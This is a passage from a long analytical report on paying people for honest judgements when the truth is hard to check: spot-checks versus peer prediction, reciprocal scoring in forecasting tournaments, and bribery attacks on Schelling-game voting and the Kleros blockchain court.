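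The journal could also pay more for matching the expert than for matching a peer. If it uses the expert 10% of the time, it has to pay only 1.2 times as much to keep an honest panel honest. To break a consensus on "sound", it has to pay about 33 times as much, or about $330 if it pays $10 for matching a peer.

That multiple is so high because the prize for matching the expert has to exceed the reward for matching colleagues, and the journal pays both. If the journal paid a flat fee whenever it didn't use the expert, the reviewer's pay would no longer depend on her colleagues' answers. Once she had read the paper, any prize for matching the expert would be enough to make her report the flaw.

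### Cheap cues and flat pay

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) studied this alternative in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth: Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse*.

People usually have more than one kind of evidence. A student marking another student's essay can read it carefully or just glance at its length, formatting and grammar. Someone reviewing a restaurant can judge it by the decor without eating there. These cues take little effort to observe, and people tend to agree on them, so they work well for matching other people's answers.

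Gao and colleagues prove that when such cues exist, an organiser who doesn't know how people's evidence is distributed can't guarantee that honesty pays best. Suppose that under a given payment rule, respondents would report honestly with either of two patterns of evidence, but would earn more with one than the other. If the better-paid pattern describes what students see when they look at an essay's length, and the other describes what they learn about its quality, students will earn more by reporting length. If reading takes effort, they are better off reporting length even when the two patterns are identical, because they earn the same for less work. This result generalises the earlier example, in which reviewers who judged papers by length earned more than four times as much as honest ones.

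Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020) argue in *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* that students in a large class could arrive at similar marks by combining several superficial features, even if it might seem unlikely that they would all pick the same cue. In this later version of their work, they also allow the cue to carry some information about quality, as good grammar probably does.

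The remedy in both papers is the spot-check, which means scoring a randomly chosen answer against a trusted expert. The organiser can then do one of two things with the unchecked answers: score them with a peer prediction rule, or pay a flat fee for them. With a flat fee, the lowest rate of checking that makes honest work the best choice is

cost of the work / (average pay from a check after working − average pay from a check without working)

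The rate doesn't depend on what anyone else does, so honest work is a dominant strategy.

Gao and colleagues prove that, under a simple condition, making honesty the best-paid equilibrium with peer prediction takes at least as many checks as making honesty dominant with a flat fee, even though peer prediction uses extra information. The condition is that, before any checks and even if the work took no effort, relying on the cue is an equilibrium that pays everyone at least as much as honesty. They show that the condition holds under every applicable peer prediction rule they knew of when the cue is equally likely to point to each answer.

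The reviewer example shows how large the difference can be (again an original calculation). Suppose the journal uses the multi-task rule, which adds points when a reviewer matches a colleague on the same paper and subtracts points when they match on different papers. Each point is worth $2,000. When the journal checks a paper, it applies the same rule but replaces the colleague with an expert who is always correct. Reading a paper takes effort that a reviewer values at $100, and half of all papers are long, regardless of quality.

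| | Reads and reports honestly | Judges by length |
|---|---|---|
| Average pay when the expert checks | $384 | $0 |
| Average pay when compared with a colleague who does the same | $230 | $1,000 |
| Cost of effort | $100 | $0 |

With a flat fee for unchecked papers, the journal has to check 26% of papers (100/384). If it instead pays reviewers for matching their colleagues on unchecked papers, it has to check 75% before honest reviewers earn as much as those who judge by length.

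Gao and colleagues explain the result by saying that peer prediction can motivate people only as a group. If everyone else is judging by length, the payment rule rewards a reviewer for doing the same, and the checks have to outweigh that reward. With a flat fee, the checks only have to outweigh her reluctance to read the paper. Gao and colleagues also say that a peer-grading system of this kind worked effectively over three years in a large class, which is encouraging, though they were evaluating a system they had designed.

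They list the case of people who always work hard, like Anna, as a question for future research.

### Does peer prediction really make things worse?

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, set out to "refute, or at least qualify" that conclusion. They attribute it to three features of the model: payments add up task by task, the amounts are fixed, and everyone who makes no effort sees exactly the same cue.

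Fixing the amounts matters because an organiser who pays more can check less. If a point were worth $20,000 instead of $2,000, the flat-fee journal above would have to check only 2.6% of its papers. We therefore can't judge a method well by its minimum rate of checking unless we also know how much the organiser is willing to pay. Xu and colleagues prefer to ask how much money it takes to get a given level of effort, and they favour tournaments, which pay people according to their rank.

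They then express the value of a peer prediction rule as the share of tasks an organiser would have to check to motivate people equally well. In one simulation, 50 workers each labelled 50 items, and five workers labelled each item. At a moderately high level of effort, paying for agreement did better than checking 60% of the items. Several rules based on mutual information did slightly worse than checking 50%. At low effort, all the rules were much less useful because a worker's peers gave noisy answers.

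But these simulated workers always report what they see, and a worker who makes no effort sees random noise. They have no cue to coordinate on, so the simulation can't show how well the rules prevent workers from coordinating on one. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that cues that take little effort to judge could still be a very strong objection to peer prediction in practice. They give the example of people who rate a chatbot's answers and find it much easier to judge whether an answer sounds authoritative than whether it is true.

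The two results are fairly consistent. Rewarding agreement between peers can replace a lot of expert checking when the easiest thing to report is noise, but it may do more harm than good when the easiest thing to report is a cue that everyone can see. Most tasks that involve a document seem to have such a cue, so an organiser should look for one before choosing a payment rule.

### Paying for what the cheap cues miss

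A journal can't always find an expert to check papers. In *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) propose a way to get evidence that takes effort to gather from respondents without one. Their example question is which American state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. Someone who knows this also knows that most people will say Florida, so she would say Florida too if she were paid for matching other people's answers.

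They propose using that extra knowledge. They assume that people who have more expertise, or who make more effort, know what people with less of either would say. For example, a careful marker can tell what a student who only checked the grammar would think of an essay. The organiser therefore asks each marker for her own judgement and invites her to report the superficial judgements too. The organiser pays little for information about the superficial features, and a lot for information about quality that those features don't already provide.

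In their example, each essay is good or bad, well or badly written, and long or short. Quality and writing go together 80% of the time, and length is unrelated to either. Markers always see the length correctly, judge the writing correctly 90% of the time, and judge quality correctly only 70% of the time. Kong and Schoenebeck calculate how much information one marker's reports share with another's, using natural logarithms instead of the base-2 logarithms that give bits:

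| What the marker looks at | All information shared with a peer | Information about the peer's quality judgement, beyond length and writing |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.693 | 0 |
| Length and writing | 0.919 | 0.0041 |
| Length, writing and quality | 0.931 | 0.0115 |

If the organiser paid for all shared information equally, a marker who never judged quality would earn almost 99% as much as one who did. In the last column, a marker who judges quality earns 2.8 times as much as one who stops after assessing the writing.

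The amounts in that column are tiny, so the organiser has to multiply them by a large number. In the example, two of the ten markers can judge quality for 5 units of effort, while the other eight need 10. The cheapest arrangement pays almost nothing for information about length, 0.56 per unit for writing, and 424 per unit for quality. The two efficient markers then earn 5 each, just enough to cover their effort, and the others are better off staying out.

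This is the most promising answer to the problem of low-effort cues, because it pays people for noticing that a well-written essay is wrong. But its requirements are demanding. At least two markers must find it worthwhile to judge quality, because a lone expert would have nobody to match. The organiser must either know which cues take little effort or have enough tasks to learn this from the answers. Multiplying a small quantity by 424 also multiplies any error in estimating it, so a marker's pay could depend heavily on luck.

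The assumption about what experts know has some support. In *Eliciting Thinking Hierarchy without a Prior*, Kong, Li and colleagues (2021) rank answers by the sophistication of the people likely to give them, without knowing the correct answer. They report that this did better than choosing the most common answer. Their method helps an organiser decide which answer to believe, but the result doesn't show that people would do the extra work for the payments in the 2018 scheme.

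### Predicting the expert

When the organiser judges answers against an expert's, respondents have a reason to predict what the expert will say, and sometimes the organiser wants them to. Astral Codex Ten describes a 2018 proposal by Buterin in which readers bet on whether a moderator would remove a comment, and the moderator rules on a random selection of the comments that readers have bet against. The aim is to apply the moderator's judgement to comments he has no time to read, so readers only need to predict his rulings accurately.

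When a journal uses an expert's opinion as a substitute for the truth about a paper, it rewards reviewers for repeating his mistakes. The earlier thresholds apply to an expert who errs equally often in both directions, but another expert might never criticise a good paper and sometimes overlook a flaw. If he misses more than about 21% of bad papers, a reviewer who sees a flaw will match him more often by saying "sound" than by reporting it, even if the journal compares every verdict with his. An expert who is no better than the reviewers misses 30% of bad papers, so adding him doesn't help.

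Karger and colleagues recognise the same problem with their teams. A forecaster who thinks the other team is too optimistic about pandemics has a reason to make her own forecast more optimistic. They address this by choosing forecasters with such good records that nobody would expect a bias. That is reasonable for short-term questions, but it is harder to know who is unbiased about the next century.

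Respondents also have a reason to leave out evidence that the expert lacks. Take again the respondent whose private evidence points to 200 while an equally precise published estimate points to 100. If the organiser pays her according to the squared distance from the expert's answer, her own answer should depend on what he knows:

| What the expert knows | Her best answer |
|---|---|
| The truth | 150 |
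| The published estimate, and private evidence nine times as precise as hers | 145 |
| The published estimate, and private evidence as precise as hers | 125 |
| Only the published estimate | 100 |

The organiser therefore loses little of a very well-informed expert's evidence. But an expert who has only read the same reports as everyone else moves her answer all the way back to the published figure, just as a crowd of peers would.

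Srinivasan and colleagues' self-resolving market deals with this by using a final participant who has seen everyone's forecasts. An organiser could likewise show the expert what the respondents have found before he answers. The respondents would then have a reason to tell him about unusual evidence, but also a reason to exaggerate it. A juror who noticed a forged signature on page 40 could point it out, but she would gain from this only if she expected to convince the expert.

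## Are forecasters scored against each other as accurate as those scored on outcomes?

On short-term questions, forecasters scored against each other have been about as accurate as those scored on outcomes, at least when they had to match very good forecasters. It is much less clear whether this holds for questions nobody can check.

Most of the evidence concerns reciprocal scoring, which scores forecasters by how close they come to the forecasts of another group, usually one with a strong record. Karger and colleagues tested it in two studies, released in 2021 as a preprint without peer review. They knew of little earlier evidence. Court and others (2018) had people predict films' opening-weekend takings by guessing each other's guesses, but that study had a sample of only 167 and no control group.

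### Ten questions about one day in June

In early June 2021, Karger and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid surveys, and asked them ten questions about 30 June, on topics such as new COVID-19 cases in India, the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes worldwide. Each question came with a link to historical data and a suggestion to spend up to five minutes on it. Participants gave a best guess that they thought the result was equally likely to fall above or below. They also gave four other numbers, ranging from one they thought the result had a 5% chance of falling below to one they thought it had a 95% chance of falling below.

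Everyone received $5 and was randomly assigned to one of three groups, each with five $100 prizes. In the Brier group, the prizes went to the people whose forecasts came closest to the outcomes. In the reciprocal group, they went to the people whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters, who had performed in the top 2% in earlier tournaments. In the control group, the winners were drawn at random. The final sample was 1,284 people, excluding those who rushed, failed attention checks or gave contradictory numbers.

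The main measure was the squared error of the best guess, rescaled so that the control group averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Lower is better:

| Group | People | Best guess: median error | Best guess: average error | All five numbers: median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | 0.00 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.12 | −0.51 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.18 | −0.61 |
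| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.83 | −0.82 |

The medians for the best guess were almost identical under the two scoring methods, and both were clearly better than the control group's. Chance alone would often produce a gap as large as the one between the two methods (p = 0.40). The two scored groups also put in similar effort, with the median participant spending 44 minutes on the survey under reciprocal scoring and 41 under Brier scoring, compared with 37 in the control group.

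The averages are less reassuring than the medians. A rough calculation from the published standard deviations gives a 95% range of −0.01 to 0.25 for the reciprocal group's advantage over the controls, and −0.07 to 0.19 for the Brier group's advantage over the reciprocal group. The Brier group's average advantage over the controls was only 0.18, so we can't rule out that reciprocal scoring loses the whole benefit of Brier scoring. But a few very inaccurate forecasters can distort an average, and Karger and colleagues had committed in advance to comparing medians.

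Brier scoring did better on the measure that uses all five numbers (p = 0.03), but that measure adds up the squared distance of each number from the outcome, so it penalises wide ranges even when they are honest. Suppose a forecaster gives 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 for the temperature in New York, and it turns out to be 75. Her penalty is 1,125. If she had said 78, 79, 80, 81 and 82, it would have been 135, although her best guess was the same and the outcome would have fallen outside her range. The Brier group's typical range was narrower than the reciprocal group's on eight of the ten questions and the same on the other two, so we can't tell whether Brier scoring made people more accurate or just led them to give narrower ranges.

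### How the truth entered the scores

The superforecasters on the panel competed for prizes based on what happened, as the Brier group did. They therefore had an incentive to be accurate, and the reciprocal group was scored against the panel's forecasts. This is like the journal in the last section comparing every verdict with an expert's. An organiser with an uncheckable question can't pay anyone, including the panel, based on outcomes.

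The participants may not have realised this. They were told that the superforecasters' own scores would depend on matching other superforecasters. So the study shows that ordinary people try to be accurate when they have to match skilled forecasters, even if they think those forecasters are also paid to match. It leaves open whether skilled forecasters stay accurate when they really are paid only to match each other.

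The reciprocal group also read in its instructions that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. The five $100 prizes averaged only about $1.17 per person among 428 people, so this advice may have mattered as much as the scoring. Both scored groups also read that winners could compete as superforecasters in future, while the controls read that they should answer as they would when talking with friends. These differences may account for some of the gap between the scored groups and the controls.

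Participants seem to have followed the advice. On new COVID-19 cases in India, the reciprocal group's median was about 122,000, close to the Brier group's 118,000 and far from the superforecasters' 75,000. Most people had no better way to predict the panel than to make their own forecast. This is encouraging, because the method only works if forecasting is easier than second-guessing. But everyone had the same links and five minutes to use them, so hardly anyone would have had unusual evidence to leave out. The study therefore doesn't test the main worry about rewarding agreement, which is that people will leave such evidence out.

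### Thirteen pandemic policies

The second study was closer to real use. In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of a dozen forecasters with excellent records. Each forecaster estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 as things stood, and how many would die if the government immediately imposed each of 13 policies (11 single measures and two bundles). The difference between the two forecasts was the policy's estimated effect.

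The tournament lasted two weeks. The forecasters worked alone for the first four days, and after that they could use message boards and see their own team's median forecast. They drew on epidemiological models, clinical studies, news reports and their own calculations. Each received a fee for taking part and a bonus for coming close to the other team's median.

Forecasters thought a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would save the most lives in 2020, about 48,000. They expected a $20 billion prize for a vaccine to save none that year. Their separate estimates for the three parts of the bundle add up to about 65,000 lives, so they thought the measures' effects would partly overlap. This makes sense because masks prevent fewer infections among people who are staying at home.

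The two teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For 2021, when the questions covered only five of the policies, the correlation was 0.85.

The policy estimates can't be checked, but the forecasts for the world as it stood can be compared with what happened. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021, the median forecast was about 110,000, and the typical forecaster gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000. The United States recorded almost 317,000 deaths that year by the end of September.

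Forecasters who make these errors may still rank the policies correctly. If each policy, such as a mask mandate, prevents a fixed share of deaths, forecasters who expect too few deaths will underestimate the lives saved by every policy by the same proportion. But the errors show that two teams of excellent forecasters, paid to match each other, can be badly wrong about the quantity they are forecasting.

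### Two teams can share a mistake

Karger and colleagues reasonably take the agreement between the teams as a sign that the method gives stable forecasts, but stable forecasts can still be wrong. If both teams rely on a model that is wrong by 100,000 deaths, and each adds an independent error of about 5,000, their forecasts will typically differ by only about 7,000.

The teams didn't communicate, but they could read the same papers. Astral Codex Ten compared the forecasters' ranking with the one in Brauner and colleagues, which its author considered the best paper on the subject, and found the order "basically okay". He added that even a perfect match wouldn't impress him much, because the forecasters might have found the paper and copied its results, as he would have done. The two teams may have agreed with each other for the same reason. Karger and colleagues deliberately chose policies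 that other researchers had studied extensively, and they give an early version of the Brauner paper as an example.

Later research offers a better check because it uses data the forecasters didn't have. Karger and colleagues found studies that supported the low rankings for contact tracing and for a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. But the forecasters ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single measure, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Different definitions may explain some of this disagreement. The tournament's order was stricter than most that American states imposed, and the studies may have measured what an order adds when other restrictions are already in place. The later research therefore gives the ranking some support, but it is hard to say how much.

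### What the forecasters admitted

Karger and colleagues acknowledge four ways reciprocal scoring can go wrong: forecasters may expect the other team to be biased, leave out evidence that the other team lacks, do too little work, or cheat. Their answers to the first three were to recruit people with strong records, use large teams that share what they find, and require visible contributions to the discussion.

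An anonymous survey after the COVID-19 tournament suggests that some of these problems occurred even among elite forecasters. Of the 19 who completed it, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else. Forecasters could give several reasons for doing so:

| Reason for departing from one's own belief | Forecasters |
|---|---|
| Own team's median was a good guide to the other team's, even if inaccurate | 7 |
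| Could see patterns in how forecasters would respond | 5 |
| Expected the other team to be biased in a certain direction | 4 |
| Might have had information that the other team lacked | 3 |

Those seven put the average gap between their beliefs and their reports at 15%, which Karger and colleagues call minimal. But 15% of the 2020 forecast is 42,000 deaths, nearly as many as the best bundle was supposed to prevent. If a forecaster shifted her forecasts with and without the policy in the same direction, much of the gap would cancel out in the difference between them, but some might remain.

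The teams were also much smaller than the remedy for private evidence requires. A team of 50 would almost never miss the obscure article in the earlier example, which each member had a 10% chance of finding. A team of 12 would miss it 28% of the time (0.9^12), so a forecaster who has read the article has much more reason to leave it out of their forecast.

Scoring forecasters against each other lets friends cheat by agreeing on a number, which would gain them nothing if they were scored on real events. Karger and colleagues suggest keeping the teams anonymous, monitoring how forecasters reason, using more than two teams, and scoring people against randomly chosen members of other teams. But if the platform shows each team its own median, as it did in this tournament, one friend could simply tell the other their team's median. Using more teams would make this harder, because a cheater would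 need friends on more of them. Astral Codex Ten doubted that these precautions would stop a dedicated cheater, but noted that people can cheat in any tournament and that most tournaments manage anyway.

### When a bigger prize means less research

Karger and colleagues also offer a formal argument that reciprocal scoring produces both honesty and effort. In their model, each forecaster tries to minimise

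*t*(*f* − *θ*)² + *π*(*f* − *f̄*)² + *C*(*e*)

Here *f* is her forecast, *θ* is the truth and *f̄* is the average forecast. The number *t* is how much she cares about being right for its own sake, and *π* is the size of the prize for matching. *C*(*e*) is the cost of her effort, *e*, which is also the precision of the private signal she gets from it, so that doubling her effort halves the variance of its error. The argument goes like this:

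1. Her best forecast is a weighted average of her estimate of the truth and her estimate of the average forecast.
2. She has no evidence except her private signal, so that is her estimate of the truth.
3. If the others report their signals, the errors cancel out in a large group and the average forecast equals the truth. Her signal is therefore also her estimate of the average forecast.
4. Both estimates are the same, so she reports her signal, however large the prize is.
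5. A larger prize makes errors more costly, so she works harder to get a precise signal.

This model leaves out public information. When everyone also knows a published figure, forecasters give their private signals less weight as the prize grows.

They may also do less research. The following table (an original calculation, not a published result) adds a published figure with a precision of 1 to the model. It sets *t* at 1 and assumes that each unit of precision costs a forecaster 1/16:

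| Prize for matching (*π*) | Research without a published figure | Research with a published figure | Weight on private signal with a published figure | Squared error of the group's average with a published figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0.06 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 8 | 12 | 3 | 25% | 0.56 |
| 15 | 16 | 0 | 0% | 1.00 |

Without a published figure, larger prizes always produce more research, and the average of a large group is exactly right. When a figure is published, a prize of 3 produces a little more research than no prize, a prize of 8 produces no more than no prize, and at 15 everyone repeats the published figure. The group's average becomes less accurate with each increase in the prize. It worsens even between the first two rows, where forecasters do more research, because they use less of what they learn.

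A forecaster gains from research only as far as it changes her answer. In this model, however much effort research takes, a slightly larger prize increases research only if forecasters give their private signals more than half the weight in their answers. If the published figure is already better than what they would find out without a prize, any prize for matching each other's answers discourages further research.

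The model assumes all research is private, so two people who both work hard never find the same thing. But much of the work in the COVID-19 tournament was reading studies that the other team could also find, and a prize for matching may well encourage that. It is less likely to encourage research that only one forecaster would think of doing.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In March 2022, Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring for questions about existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute tried a version of it from June to October that year, in its tournament about threats to humanity. The participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as nuclear war, pandemics and artificial intelligence.

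According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute gave bonuses to people who both wrote persuasive explanations and predicted other participants' forecasts well. Participants gave their own estimates separately, which is an improvement on the COVID-19 tournament because a forecaster who thinks the others are wrong can predict their answers without changing her own. But a bonus for predicting others gives her no direct reason to work on her own estimate.

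The typical expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the typical superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. People who were better at predicting the other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates for every source of risk.

The lower estimates are not necessarily more likely to be right, because a forecaster who assumes that others think as she does will predict them well if her views are typical, whether or not those views are correct. The institute said it was testing these predictions as an early indicator of reliability.

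Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that superforecasters and experts didn't change each other's views much in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. This is awkward for reciprocal scoring because the organiser's choice of panel largely determines the answer. A forecaster paid to match the superforecasters should say that the chance of extinction is about 1%, and one paid to match the experts should say about 6%.

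One way round this is to have forecasters predict each camp's views separately. Karger and colleagues discuss such a proposal in their 2021 preprint. Scoblic and others identified four schools of thought about China and argued that the best forecasters would be able to predict what each school would say. This would reward people for understanding views they don't share, but the organiser would still have to decide which school to believe.

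The wording of a question can also shift everyone's answers in the same direction. A reader of the institute's report noted that when the institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds instead of percentages, their estimates were about a million times lower. One of the institute's employees, writing in a personal capacity, thought the effect would be smaller among experts and superforecasters. But if wording has even a fraction of that effect on them, two panels that answer the same badly worded question could agree closely just because of its wording.

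Participants' comments also suggest that the remedies for problems with reciprocal scoring can work against each other. Anonymity makes cheating harder, but it may also make forecasters care less about what their teammates think of them, which is supposed to keep them working. One participant felt no connection to a team of "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames" and said that feedback often took more than a week to arrive. According to one commenter's account of the report, 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out.

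### How the forecasts have turned out

The 38 questions that had resolved by 2025 give some idea of how good a panel these forecasters would make. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and that both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, which assumed either that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which these algorithms predict well.

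Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which supports scoring people against a group's median instead of a single forecaster's prediction. But the median was no more accurate than extending the trend.

A direct test of reciprocal scoring would check whether the participants who predicted others well in 2022 were more accurate on the resolved questions than those who predicted others badly. The institute's summary instead compares superforecasters, experts, the public and the algorithms. Accuracy on the resolved questions also had no link with views about long-term risk, so it doesn't support the lower risk estimates from people who were good at predicting others.

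The largest errors were about AI. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to the results that AI systems later achieved on four tests, while experts had given 24.6%. One of these results was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

Suppose a forecaster in 2022 thought the chance was 30%, and an organiser paid her according to the squared distance between her answer and the superforecasters' figure. If she could guess their figure, her best answer would have been 2.3%. Her Brier score would then have been 0.95, worse than the 0.49 she would have received for saying what she believed. The superforecasters had earned their reputations on other kinds of questions, and in 2022 neither she nor the organiser could have shown that the superforecasters'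 record was a poor guide to this one.

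## Can the vote be bought, and do blockchain courts guard against it?

The superforecasters who misjudged the Mathematical Olympiad were trying to be right, but when a vote decides who gets the money in a blockchain contract, someone may pay the voters to be wrong. In January 2015 the computer scientist Andrew Miller thought of a bribe that costs the briber nothing if it works. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) explains why it threatens every Schelling game of this kind.

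### The P + epsilon attack

Suppose 101 voters have to say whether a builder finished a roof on time, and he didn't. Each voter earns 10 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. The builder promises 11 to everyone who votes "yes" if "no" wins. If "yes" wins, he pays nothing. A voter then faces these payments:

| | Most others vote "no" (true) | Most others vote "yes" (false) |
|---|---|---|
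| **She votes "no"** | 10 | 0 |
| **She votes "yes"** | 11, from the builder | 10 |

"Yes" pays more in both columns, so she doesn't need to predict the others at all. Even if she is certain that the bribe will fail, she should vote "yes", because the builder bears the cost of failure. If everyone reasons this way, "yes" wins unanimously, the system pays the usual reward of 10, and the builder pays nothing. (P is the ordinary reward, and epsilon is the small amount the briber adds to it.)

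If the other 100 voters split evenly, her vote decides the result and she earns 10 either way. In every other case, she earns more by voting "yes".

The builder needs the voters to believe he will pay. If "no" wins, at most 50 people can have voted "yes", so he has to commit 550. He could lock that sum in a contract that pays out automatically, leave it with a trusted third party, or rely on his reputation. If the attack succeeds, he gets the whole sum back and has lost only the use of it for a while.

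The argument assumes that voters care only about money. Buterin points out that the same attack should work on Bitcoin, where a briber could promise slightly more than the usual reward to anyone who helps extend a fraudulent version of the ledger. Bitcoin had survived anyway, and he suggests that enough participants may be altruistic to make attackers doubt they would succeed.

### Making the bribe more expensive

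Paul Sztorc, who designed a prediction market called Truthcoin, proposed that voters put down large deposits and that the minority lose more when the vote is closer. In a near tie, the minority would lose its entire deposit. If each voter deposited 1,000, a promise of 11 would no longer tempt anyone who feared a close defeat. The builder would have to offer more than 1,000 per vote and commit more than 50,000 in total.

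Buterin objects that the attack still works and still costs the briber nothing if it succeeds. Sztorc's rule only raises the sum the briber must be able to show. That may be enough when little is at stake, but a briber who hopes to win millions can afford to lock up 50,000 for a week.

Buterin also considered letting each vote decide who had deserved the rewards in the previous one. A briber would then have to be ready to corrupt every later vote too. But if the briber did pay everyone in one distant vote, voters in the earlier ones would expect this and side with him. Buterin concluded that large deposits give about the same protection more simply.

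Sztorc's rule is also meant to make conspirators distrust each other. A voter who hears "let's all vote yes" has to wonder whether the speaker plans to vote "no" and collect the voter's deposit. In a later post for the Ethereum Foundation (2015), Buterin replied that blockchains are very good at removing this kind of doubt. A conspirator can reveal her sealed vote early, and others can check it against the hash. She can also lock up money that she will lose if she changes her vote.

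He suggested letting anyone bet secretly on how a particular voter will vote. Suppose 20% of voters say "yes". Someone who bet 100 that a particular voter would say "yes" gains 80 from her if she does and pays her 20 if she doesn't. A bettor who knows nothing about her breaks even on average, but one who has been shown her vote by her makes a sure profit, so she has a good reason to keep it secret. However, the scheme also lets people harass honest voters by forcing them to gamble, and it punishes anyone whose sources are predictable, such as a voter known to take prices from one exchange.

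### Outbidding the briber

The voters could try to collect the builder's bribe while still letting the truth win. If 51 of them vote "no" and 50 vote "yes", the truth wins, and together they earn 1,060 instead of the usual 1,010. Buterin considered having each voter choose at random, with a 60% chance of voting for the truth, but found this unstable. As long as the truth is likely to win, each voter does better by always voting "yes" and collecting the bribe. An exact 51–50 split is barely stable, because a "no" voter who switched would make "yes" win and still earn 10. The voters would have to agree on who votes which way, and 51 of them would have to accept the smaller payment.

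The homeowner could also offer a bribe. (The figures in this paragraph and the next are original calculations.) If she copies the builder and promises 11 to "no" voters if "no" loses, voters should each back the side they expect to lose, and the result is close to a coin toss. To make "no" the best vote in every case, she also has to pay "no" voters more than 1 extra when "no" wins. An extra payment of 2 would cost her 202 if all 101 voters voted "no".

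If the builder then raises his promise to 50, she has to raise her extra payment above 40, which costs her more than 4,040. If she succeeds, nobody votes "yes" and the builder still pays nothing. A bidding war therefore favours the briber, who only has to lock up money, while the defender has to spend it. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, suggests that even a plain SchellingCoin may be somewhat resistant to attack, though systems with extra protections are probably safer.

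### Splitting the system in two

All of these defences share a weakness. If 80% of the votes are for "yes", nobody can tell from the votes alone whether the roof was finished or the voters took a bribe. Buterin (2015), in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, calls a system objective if people can use it safely knowing only its rules and its published data. His alternative is a subjective system, whose users also rely on what they know about the world.

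When voters disagree, such a system splits into two versions, each with its own currency. Each version treats one answer, "yes" or "no", as correct and rewards the people who voted for it. Users then decide which version to ask their next question. If they know the roof was late, they should prefer the version in which truthful voters hold more of the currency, and the other version's currency should lose its value.

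Buterin proposed splitting only when someone raises an alarm, because splitting over every disagreement would be exhausting. With a normal reward of 10, that person would put down a deposit of 500. She would gain 550 in the honest version if the majority had lied, but lose 600 if the majority had been right. Liars would lose 100 each in the honest version, so a bribe of 11 would no longer be worth taking. As long as users abandon the dishonest version, telling the truth becomes the only equilibrium.

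Computer programs can't inspect the roof, but they can follow whichever currency has the higher market price. An attacker could push up the price of the dishonest currency for a while, but he would be buying something he expects to become nearly worthless.

This is the most convincing defence against bribery, but it works only if users can recognise the truth. Most people could tell which version had the wrong temperature for Berlin. But if a system split over how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, users would have to choose between the versions as the voters did, by guessing or following the crowd.

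Augur, a prediction market built on Ethereum, has a mechanism of this kind. Lesaege, George and Ast (2021), in *Kleros*, propose adapting it for a blockchain court, where a close vote might mean an attack, a deep disagreement about principles, or an honest disagreement about one case. Splitting makes sense after an attack but would needlessly divide people who merely disagree about one case. Under their proposal, anyone in the minority could therefore state how much support a breakaway version must have before she joins it. (*Forking in effort-intensive Schelling game systems* takes up the related problem of cases that take real work to review.)

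Splitting also doesn't reverse the disputed payment. Lesaege and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with a majority could still decide the current case. The builder's friends might be left with worthless tokens, but the builder would keep the money for the roof.

### How Kleros works

Kleros is a court that runs on Ethereum. Its designers give the example of a client in France who hires a programmer in Guatemala to build a website and thinks the result is much worse than they had agreed. The job is worth a few hundred dollars, too little to justify hiring a lawyer abroad. If their contract names Kleros as the arbitrator, the case goes like this:

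1. People who want to be jurors have already staked Kleros's token, PNK, in a court that suits their skills.
2. A program draws a small jury at random. Someone with twice as many tokens at stake has twice the chance in each draw, and one person can receive several votes.
3. The jurors read the evidence and the court's written policy.
4. Each juror submits a hash of her vote, a random number and her address, much as in SchellingCoin, and reveals the vote later. Courts that handle small cases can choose open voting instead.
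5. Anyone unhappy with the result can pay for an appeal to a new jury, which has twice as many members as the last one, plus one. A jury of three becomes seven, then 15, 31, 63 and 127.
6. When the appeals end, every juror whose vote differs from the final ruling loses a deposit. Within each round, the jurors who agreed with that ruling share the lost deposits and the fees.

Because the final ruling decides who gets paid, a juror can profit by disagreeing with her own jury. Suppose each juror's fee is 10 and her deposit is 100, and one juror is sure that both her colleagues will wrongly back the programmer. If she joins them and the ruling stands, she earns 10. If she dissents and an appeal reverses the ruling, she collects all three fees and both colleagues' deposits, 230 in total. Either way, she loses her deposit if her vote differs from the final ruling. By another of this report's own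 calculations, she should dissent if she thinks the chance of reversal is above 25%, which means she should never dissent if there are no appeals.

This improves on the plain game. In *Cryptoeconomics in Kleros*, a forum discussion, Jon, who worked at the Ethereum Foundation, worried that a juror with a good but unusual argument would vote with the crowd instead. Kleros replied that jurors on appeal can read the earlier jurors' explanations. A juror who spots a forged signature on page 40 can therefore point it out to the whole of the next jury, provided that someone pays for an appeal.

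Each appeal costs more than the last. Kleros lets outsiders pay the fees for a side they expect to win, in return for a share of what the other side put up. But some of that money goes to the jurors, so the two sides' backers lose money as a group. Lesaege and colleagues admit that in some cases neither side may be worth backing.

### What larger juries can correct

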